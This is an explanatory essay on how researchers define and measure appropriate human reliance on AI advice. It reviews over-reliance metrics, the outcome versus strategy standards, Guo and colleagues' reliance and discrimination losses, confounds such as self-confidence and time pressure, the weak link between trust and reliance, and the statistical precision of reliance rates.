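In their April 2026 review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, which compares the person's final answer only with the advice and the truth. Another ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, which adds the person's first answer to the comparison. Two took the "dominance" view, introduced by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

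The three views classify the same event differently. If Carol, the system and her final answer are all wrong, the case is over-reliance in the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. A correct switch is "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, so a high rate of what that view calls over-reliance could be a good result.

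The studies also used many different metrics, often several at once:

| Metric | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis think the field has somewhat neglected the latter. If a study reports only over-reliance, any intervention that discourages people from using the AI can look like a success. An officer who rejected all advice would have an over-reliance rate of zero, but would be right in only the 20 cases where the system was wrong.

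Like "switch fraction", "over-reliance rate" can refer to more than one calculation. In their main text, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which gives Carol a rate of 13/20, or 65 percent. The formula in their appendix divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives 7/38, or 18 percent. Dividing harmful switches by the cases where she was initially right and the advice was wrong gives 7/14, or 50 percent.

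In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but seven used a simulated AI and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. This lack of expertise matters for the relative measures because people can only reject wrong advice correctly if they know something about the task. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews, which people do barely better than chance, so the participants had little knowledge with which to judge the advice. An experienced loan officer judging advice about loans might have much more.

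Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers have rarely studied how appropriate reliance develops over time. Most studies measured one-off interactions, although people may rely on an AI differently after a few rounds. Such changes are hard to measure, partly because few decisions are informative. If Carol's 100 decisions are divided into four blocks of 25, each block contains on average only 3.5 cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong. One different decision would change her relative self-reliance in a block by almost 30 percentage points. Tracking one person would take far more decisions, and tracking a group would still require enough wrong advice in every block.

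Researchers can increase the number of such cases by selecting more of the system's errors. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 percent accurate on hotel reviews in general, but they chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. This made relative self-reliance easier to measure but changed how much reliance was sensible.

### Outcomes or strategies?

The error rates and the relative measures both score each decision by its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this *outcome-graded* reliance and distinguishes it from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was sensible given how well the person and the AI could be expected to perform.

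The two standards can conflict. When Carol disagrees with the system, the system is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63 percent. If nothing in an application indicates which of them is right, her best strategy is to follow the advice every time. She would then get 80 cases right, one more than she did by using her own judgement, but her over-reliance rate would be 100 percent and her relative self-reliance zero.

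The outcome standard can also reward bad strategies. If an officer rejects a usually better adviser on a hunch and happens to be right, the refusal counts as correct.

Some definitions mix the two standards. According to He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), people rely appropriately if they follow a system in situations where it outperforms humans and, ideally, reject its advice whenever it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time on a type of loan that people judge correctly 70 percent of the time. By this definition, people should follow the AI on every such loan, but ideally they should also reject its advice on the one in five it gets wrong.

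Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which don't. If all errors are random, they write, people should always follow an AI that is better on average than they are and never follow one that is worse. They intend their measures for tasks with a substantial share of systematic errors, where people have some chance of telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

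In their own experiment, it is unclear how much chance people had to tell right advice from wrong. They describe the relative AI reliance of 29.6 percent as severe under-reliance. But on the selected reviews, the AI was right 50 percent of the time and people about 55 percent. For someone who could not tell right advice from wrong, the best strategy on these reviews was never to switch, so even 29.6 percent was too much. However, participants did not know this and received no figures for the AI's accuracy. If they had known that it was 86 percent accurate in general, they would have had good reason to follow it. A strategy standard therefore has to specify what the person could have known, just as the optimal sampling standard for monitoring had to.

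The outcome standard is easier to defend when people can check an answer quickly. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI claims there is a way through a maze. Without further help, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its proposed path, the person can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. Accepting a path that crosses a wall is then both a wrong outcome and a bad strategy, because checking would have taken seconds.

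Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when the explanations make such checking possible. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the combination did better than the person or the AI alone. None of the other 24 showed a clear benefit from explanations, although in three, people did better with the AI's advice whether or not they saw an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves in a paper arguing for this theory. Classifying the explanations before anyone knew the results would make for a stronger test.

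### Separating the rate of reliance from the choice of cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the strategy standard into a calculation. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. This is the switch fraction among initial disagreements, so Carol and Dan both have a level of 23/38, or 61 percent.

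Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, but not the outcome of the particular case.

Suppose the loan applications contain enough information to divide the 38 disagreements into two groups. The advice is right in 21 of the 23 cases in the first group and in 3 of the 15 cases in the second. The ideal decision-maker follows the advice in the first group and keeps the person's answer, which is right 12 times, in the second. Together with the 56 cases where both were right from the start, this gives 56 + 21 + 12 = 89 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this score the *rational benchmark*. The *rational baseline* is the better score of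 always following the AI and always following the person, which here is 80.

A person's shortfall from the benchmark of 89 has two parts. The *reliance loss* is the difference between the benchmark and the best score that the ideal decision-maker could achieve at that person's reliance level. It comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

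| Person | Followed in disagreements | Correct decisions | Best at the same level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 23 of 38 | 79 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Dan | 23 of 38 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows | 38 of 38 | 80 | 80 | 9 | 0 |
| Never follows | 0 of 38 | 70 | 70 | 19 | 0 |

The losses in the table are in decisions per 100. Guo and colleagues divide them by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 9 here. Carol's discrimination loss is then 10/9, or 111 percent, so it is larger than the total possible gain from combining her judgement with the AI's.

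By this standard, Carol neither over-relies nor under-relies, although her conventional over-reliance rate is 65 percent. She needs help recognising which advice to follow. Telling her to trust the system less would not solve her problem, because she already follows it as often as she should. The officer who always follows the advice scores almost the same as Carol for the opposite reason, and would benefit from following it less often, provided they chose the right cases to refuse.

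Measuring losses in payoffs also prevents small mistakes from looking large. If neither Carol nor the system had any useful information about loans, her score would be equally poor however often she followed the advice.

Payoffs can also justify following advice that is probably wrong. Suppose the system warns that a loan applicant will default, and the warning has a 30 percent chance of being right. Lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 10,000 dollars, while refusing someone who would have repaid costs it 1,000 dollars. The expected cost is 700 dollars (0.7 × 1,000) if the bank follows the warning and 3,000 dollars (0.3 × 10,000) if it ignores it. Most such refusals would count as over-reliance by the outcome standard, although they save the bank money on average.

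### What the framework found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and others had people answer law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They therefore recommend explanations that help people see when the AI is likely to fail, instead of ones meant to adjust people's overall trust in it.

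In the second experiment, Lai and Tan had people identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers. With so little to gain, a failure to outperform the AI is weak evidence of how people rely on it. Participants did better when they were told how accurate the AI was than when parts of the review were highlighted. The reliance losses were similar, but those told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

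In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So answering first seems to have brought the rate of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to rely on the AI.

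These results depend on how well researchers can estimate the ideal decision-maker's score. If every case is different, they have no similar cases from which to calculate how often the advice is right. If they then treat the observed results as the complete truth, they give the ideal decision-maker perfect knowledge of each outcome, which turns the strategy standard back into an outcome standard. In the loan example, the benchmark would rise from 89 to 94, because either the human or the advice was right in all but six cases. Dan would then have a discrimination loss of 4 decisions, even though he had made the best possible use of the information.

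Guo and colleagues used this upper estimate in their main analysis. They also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on held-out data, and they report that this estimate supported their conclusions. The true benchmark should lie between the two, so the evidence that the discrimination loss is large is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

The framework also requires the person to answer first and then choose between that answer and the AI's. It does not yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value between the two. It also does not show why someone chose the wrong cases in which to rely on the AI. Carol may misjudge when the system is reliable, and information about its errors would then help. Or she may misjudge when she herself is reliable, and would then need feedback on her own decisions.

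## What else can produce the same reliance rate?

Carol and Dan each switched to the system's answer in 23 of 38 disagreements, but they may have had different reasons. Carol may have been hurrying to clear a backlog, while Dan may have doubted his knowledge of loans. If so, a bank that wanted them to follow the system less often would have to give Carol more time and Dan more training. To find out what produces a rate, researchers change one possible cause and keep the system the same.

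### Self-confidence

In Lee's pasteurisation experiments, operators' use of automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Someone can therefore rely more on an unchanged system because they have lost confidence in themselves.

Patton's 2023 dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, reports three experiments. In the first, participants ran a simulated warehouse in an easier and a harder version. People with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more, but task difficulty made no difference, and the harder version had not lowered participants' self-confidence. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, perceived workload influenced use. A harder task may therefore raise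 reliance only if people notice that it is harder.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2025 study, found that people's self-confidence influenced how likely they were to follow an AI, regardless of its stated accuracy. It estimates that perfect control over self-confidence could improve performance by 47.6 percent where people rely too little on the AI and 51.6 percent where they rely too much. These are upper limits, since no real training controls confidence perfectly.

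The order of practice may also matter. Patton cites a study by Moray and colleagues in which operators were more confident in their own performance if they had done the task by hand before using the automation. In a study by de Vries and colleagues, trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who had used the automation first. The two results seem to conflict, but both suggest that changing only what participants practise first can change the reliance rate.

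To separate self-confidence from other causes, researchers can ask people how confident they are before showing the advice, then compare people with similar confidence. Asking first takes time at every decision and may make people think harder about their answer. Asking after the advice is worse because the advice may have changed their confidence, and adjusting for that change would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

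### Workload and time pressure

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) varied time pressure while keeping the system the same. Their 129 participants saw pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer. The system improved accuracy at every viewing time, and most when time pressure was high.

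As the title of the paper indicates, Hua and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance. But accuracy would have improved more under time pressure even if people had treated the system's advice in exactly the same way. Suppose they switch to the system's answer in 60 percent of disagreements, whether or not it is right. Alone, they are right in 80 percent of cases with plenty of time and 60 percent with little time, and their errors are independent of the system's:

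| | Plenty of time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreements | 25% | 42% |
| Switch fraction, initial disagreements | 60% | 60% |
| Switch fraction, all decisions | 15% | 25% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7 points | 19 points |
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 83% |

The gain in accuracy is the switch fraction among disagreements multiplied by the difference between the system's accuracy and the person's, so it grows when the person becomes less accurate. The agreement fraction falls, because people start with more disagreements and settle only 60 percent of them in the system's favour. Only the switch fraction among disagreements shows that these people handled contrary advice no differently. An experiment on workload therefore needs to collect initial answers, as Hua and colleagues did, but collecting them takes time that people under real pressure may not have.

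Time pressure does not always raise reliance. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no evidence that people depended more on an 85 percent reliable aid when they had less time. Participants were more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to rely on it. Earlier experiments that did find an effect had applied much stronger time pressure. Time pressure also made people more reluctant to report a target, with or without the aid. If compliance is measured by counting the alarms people follow, that reluctance alone would look like a drop in compliance.

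Workload can also change one measure of reliance without changing another. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which a heavier workload did not affect how often people relied on the automation or how much they trusted it, but did reduce the time they spent looking at the automated task.

### The option to check

People who cannot verify an alarm have to follow it or ignore it. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people on how the option to check alarms changes people's responses. Participants did a quality control task with the help of an alarm while working on at least one other task. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true.

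In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most people ignored many of them. In the second experiment, participants could check the raw data, which took time from another task. They ignored far fewer alarms, although the alarms were no more accurate. Making the check more work in a third experiment did not change this result, but adding another task in a fourth did.

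Manzey and colleagues also cite a review by Bliss of alarms that were true 50 to 75 percent of the time. When people could check the alarms, between 0 and 12 percent of them responded either to every alarm or to none, compared with up to 52 percent when they could not check. A group's average compliance could be the same in both situations, even if half the group had stopped judging alarms individually when they could not check them.

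The evidence on the effort of checking is mixed, because people in the AutoCAMS life-support simulation skipped the most laborious checks more often. The four alarm experiments also used different participants, which may explain part of the difference in their results. A researcher could randomly assign people to conditions with and without a check and record how often they use it. But to record each check, the researcher has to hide the information behind a click, which makes checking more deliberate than glancing at a gauge.

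### Instructions, defaults and earlier experience

People may rely on a system, or check it, because someone told them to, as the researchers did in the AutoCAMS experiments. Yet instructions do not fully control behaviour. Hua and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment in which 60 percent of the labels from a fictitious algorithm were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were unresolved. The researchers told participants to ignore the labels, but people still did better with right labels and worse with wrong ones.

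Telling people how accurate a system is also changes how much it makes sense for them to rely on it. Participants who are told that a face recognition system is right 92.3 percent of the time have good reason to follow it, whereas the people who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues received no accuracy figure. Part of any difference in reliance rates between two such studies may come from whether participants were told the system's accuracy.

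A default setting can greatly change the reliance rate without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that 30 of 100 users of an AI agent always turn on automatic approval, 20 always approve by hand and 50 keep whatever setting they find. Then 30 percent of users will have automatic approval on if the default is manual, and 80 percent will if the default is automatic. The change of default in Claude Code could cause a similar jump. None of the experiments described here varied only the default, but a company could do so by randomly assigning the default to new users. Some of them would then get the setting that the company considers worse, and the result would apply only to new users.

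To study the effect of earlier experience, researchers have to give people different histories with a system and then the same advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) does this with eight financial decisions. The researchers varied whether the AI offered advice on the first six and gave both groups identical advice on the last two. Any difference between the groups on those two decisions must then come from the first six or from chance. The drawback is that only two decisions count, so an individual's acceptance rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

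### How closely do trust and reliance correspond?

If trust were the main cause of reliance, a questionnaire about trust could replace a record of behaviour. To test this, Patton collected correlations between people's trust ratings and their *dependence*, meaning their use of automation or agreement with it. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings predicted dependence perfectly, and 0 that they did not help to predict it.

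| Trust ratings compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Observed use or agreement | .15 |
| Time spent looking at the automation or its data | −.31 |
| Self-reported frequency of generative AI use | .44 |

The average of .15 comes from 25 correlations, which range from −.23 to .71. (The dissertation's discussion gives .13.) With an average that low, differences in trust would account for only about 2 percent of the differences in dependence. In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

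The average correlation is more informative than the extremes. The correlation of .71 comes from only six people and has a 95 percent interval from about −.24 to .97, so it is compatible with no relation. Several of the other correlations appear to come from the same participants. One paper reported only its statistically significant correlation, which may make the average slightly too high.

The figure of −.31 means that people who trusted the automation more looked at it less. Patton suggested on this basis that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the figure is the average of three correlations from two papers, with 41 participants in total. A fourth correlation, of .35, came from an experiment in which people who trusted the system more clicked more often to see additional information. Patton excluded it because a click takes more effort than a glance. That reason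 is plausible, but with the fourth correlation included, the average weakens to −.14. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* calls the evidence on this question scarce.

The third correlation comes from *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), where people reported both their trust and how often they used AI. It may be higher because using AI often differs from following its advice. It may also be higher because both measures were self-reported, and someone who likes to appear enthusiastic about AI will tend to exaggerate both.

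Other recent work also finds a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as unreliable but used it anyway because it was available at any hour and they could make mistakes in private. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice, but neither AI nor human advice changed their incentivised behaviour.

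In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, more reliable automation raised both trust and dependence, but trust ratings rose twice as fast. A company that improved its system and measured only trust would therefore overestimate how much more people relied on it.

### Why a weak correlation discredits neither measure

A questionnaire can measure trust accurately, and a log can measure reliance accurately, even if trust and reliance are barely related. Self-confidence, workload and the other rival causes all affect reliance without necessarily affecting trust. According to Hoff and Bashir, whose review Patton cites, trust and reliance correspond less when people have little freedom to choose or cannot judge how much the automation is helping them.

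Imprecise measures also weaken a correlation. The reliability of a measure is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between the people rather than random error. The expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of reliance rate)

If the true correlation between trust and reliance is .50, and the reliabilities of the trust score and the reliance rate are .80 and .40, the observed correlation will be about .28. A researcher can correct for this, but needs good estimates of both reliabilities.

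All of Patton's correlations compare different people, which can hide a relation within each person. Take two hypothetical drivers who rate their trust in a navigation app before and after a week in which it makes several mistakes:

| | Trust before | Routes accepted before | Trust after | Routes accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, who knows the city | 8 | 50% | 6 | 30% |
| Finn, who does not | 5 | 80% | 3 | 60% |

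Suppose two drivers, Eva and Finn, use the same navigation app, and each accepts fewer of its routes when their trust in it falls. Eva trusts the app more than Finn does but accepts fewer of its routes, because she can find her way without it. Comparing the two drivers would wrongly suggest that trust lowers reliance.

Researchers have to measure trust repeatedly and close to the behaviour to detect how it relates to reliance within a person. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asks people to rate their trust at the end of each problem and compares the rating with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next one. It notes that earlier studies had measured people's general propensity to trust, which did not predict reliance. But frequent questions interrupt the work and remind people to think about whether the AI deserves their trust.

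A weak correlation between trust and reliance does not prove that both measures are good, because a badly worded questionnaire or an agreement fraction that consists mostly of chance agreement would also produce one. Each measure needs its own evidence. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a three-item trust scale whose scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and which predicted people's intention to rely on it. A comparable test for a reliance rate would be whether it rises when the system becomes more accurate and nothing else changes.

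### A different mix of cases

A reliance rate can also change because the mix of cases has changed. Suppose a person relies on a system in 90 percent of easy cases and 30 percent of hard ones. In a month with 80 easy and 20 hard cases, they rely on it 72 + 6 = 78 times. In a month with 20 easy and 80 hard cases, they rely on it 18 + 24 = 42 times. Their rate falls from 78 to 42 percent, although they treat each kind of case as before.

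An unchanged rate can hide a change in behaviour in the same way. If the month with 80 hard cases had also produced a rate of 78 percent, the person must have relied on the system more in at least one kind of case. They might have relied on it in 90 percent of the easy cases and 75 percent of the hard ones.

The share of alarms that are true can change while the detector stays the same. Schuler's example system sounds for 80 percent of dangers and 40 percent of harmless events. At a site where 40 of 100 events are dangerous, 57 percent of its alarms are true. At a second site, where only 10 of 100 are dangerous, it gives 8 true alarms and 36 false ones, so 18 percent are true. Operators who adapt to this will comply less at the second site, and a manager comparing the sites might wrongly conclude that the staff there distrust the system.

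Researchers can correct for this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of case, or by calculating what the overall rate would have been with a standard mix. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the person in the example would have a rate of (90 + 30) / 2, or 60 percent, in both months.

Separating cases by difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how people handled the cases. If a researcher defines hard cases as those that took people a long time, cases will look easier once people start accepting advice without checking it. Independent experts can rate the difficulty instead, but that is expensive. Dividing the cases also leaves fewer of each kind. In the month with only 20 hard cases, the person relied on the system in 6, a rate of 30 percent with a 95 percent interval from about 15 to 52 percent.

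### How precise is a rate?

A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For a share *p* of *n* independent trials, a common method is Wilson's formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. Here are the intervals for a person who relied on a system in 70 percent of trials:

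| Relied in | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 trials | 48–85% |
| 70 of 100 trials | 60–78% |
| 280 of 400 trials | 65–74% |

Twenty trials are thus enough to rule out that the person almost never relies on the system, but not enough to rule out that they rely on it half the time. They are also too few to detect a modest change. If the same person relied on the system in 10 of the next 20 trials, the rate would have fallen by 20 percentage points, but the interval for the change would run from a fall of about 45 points to a rise of about 10.

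These intervals assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true. If a person's decisions on consecutive trials correlate at .5, and the correlation halves with each additional trial between them, 20 trials provide only about as much information as 7 independent ones (20 × (1 − .5)/(1 + .5)). The interval for 14 of 20 then widens to roughly 34 to 91 percent.

Adding people usually improves the estimate of a group's average more than adding trials does. Suppose decisions by the same person correlate at .3. Then 50 people with 20 trials each provide 1,000 decisions, but only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × .3), or about 149, independent ones. With 100 people and 10 trials each, the same number of decisions provides as much information as about 270 independent ones. But ten trials per person give little information about any individual, or about how reliance changes with experience.

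### Would the same people score the same again?

If reliance is a lasting habit, people with high rates this week should also have high rates next month. *Test-retest reliability* measures this as the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It matters most to an employer who wants to use reliance rates to decide who needs training.

None of the results described here is a test-retest correlation for a reliance rate, so we can say little about how stable these rates are. Research on trust questionnaires has also concentrated on internal consistency, which is how well a person's answers to similar questions agree. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) mentions test-retest reliability but mainly examines internal consistency. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports an internal consistency of .84 for a questionnaire on how people rely on generative AI when they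 solve problems. That figure does not show whether people would give the same answers a month later, or whether they behave as they say.

When researchers do run a retest, they will need to allow for the number of trials. Suppose people's true rates average 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and nobody changes between the two sessions. Random variation will still keep the correlation below 1:

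| Trials per session | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | .38 |
| 20 | .71 |
| 100 | .92 |

A retest correlation of .38 after five trials would therefore not be evidence that anyone had changed. A high correlation would not prove that reliance was stable, either. If everyone's rate fell by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same because people would keep their places in the ranking. Such shifts happen. For example, blind compliance rose in Schuler and Yang's alarm experiment.

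With only one session, a researcher can compare each person's rate on odd-numbered trials with their rate on even-numbered ones. This takes little effort, but tiredness or a bad mood that day affects both halves alike. A real retest requires a second session with new cases of equal difficulty, and some participants will not come back. With AI products, the researcher also has to make sure the company has not updated the system between sessions.

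### From the laboratory to work

The people whose reliance matters most are officials, doctors and drivers at work, but many of the measurements come from experiments with volunteers. One difference between these settings is how often the system is wrong. The real face recognition network behind Hua and colleagues' experiment classified all 78 pairs of faces correctly, so they made the simulated system err on six pairs to see whether people would catch the mistakes. The average participant finished in about 22 minutes. A passport officer who checked one passport a minute, using a system that erred once in every 1,000, would need 100 hours of work to meet six errors.

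People tend to catch a smaller share of automation failures when failures are rarer, so laboratory studies with frequent errors may underestimate the share that people would miss at work. Making errors as rare as they are at work would solve this problem but leave very few to measure. At one error in 1,000, all 129 participants together would have seen about ten errors instead of 774.

Low stakes could have the opposite effect, because people have less reason to look for mistakes when nobody suffers from them. In the first of the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants earned 7 euros plus a bonus of up to 8 euros for good performance. Vereschak and colleagues recommend that participants always have something at stake, and that experiments last long enough to capture several stages of trust. Both make a study more expensive, and no bonus is comparable to the harm from a missed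 diagnosis or a wrongful arrest.

Laboratory participants may also lack professional experience. Hua and colleagues recruited theirs through an online research platform. How much that matters depends on the task. They note that professionals who compare faces at work can be no better than beginners, although highly trained facial examiners are better. For face matching, volunteers may therefore be a fair substitute for some passport officers in skill. But officers also have supervisors, queues and habits. Vereschak and colleagues point out that some decisions at work, such as college admissions, may involve a group, while experiments usually test people alone.

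Participants in experiments also know they are being watched, and may check more than they otherwise would. Field studies can have the same problem: the volunteers in the four-week Volvo trial drove cars full of recording equipment. Routine logs are less intrusive, but they usually contain neither the person's initial answer nor the correct one.

None of the studies described here measured the same people's reliance on the same system both in an experiment and at work. The X-ray experiment by Fogliato and colleagues came fairly close because it tested professionals, but it used X-rays of past animal patients, so the answers could no longer affect treatment. A direct comparison would take cases that staff had already decided with the system at work and give them to the same staff again in an experiment. If they accepted 85 percent of proposals at work and 70 percent in the experiment, the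 case mix could not explain the difference. But some people would remember the cases, and the employer would have to pay experts to redo finished work.

Planting errors in live work would test reliance when the outcomes matter. But someone would have to withdraw each planted error before it did any harm, so the method suits a loan application that waits a day for approval better than a car that brakes in half a second. Staff would also have to learn about the practice at some point, and might then check more carefully.
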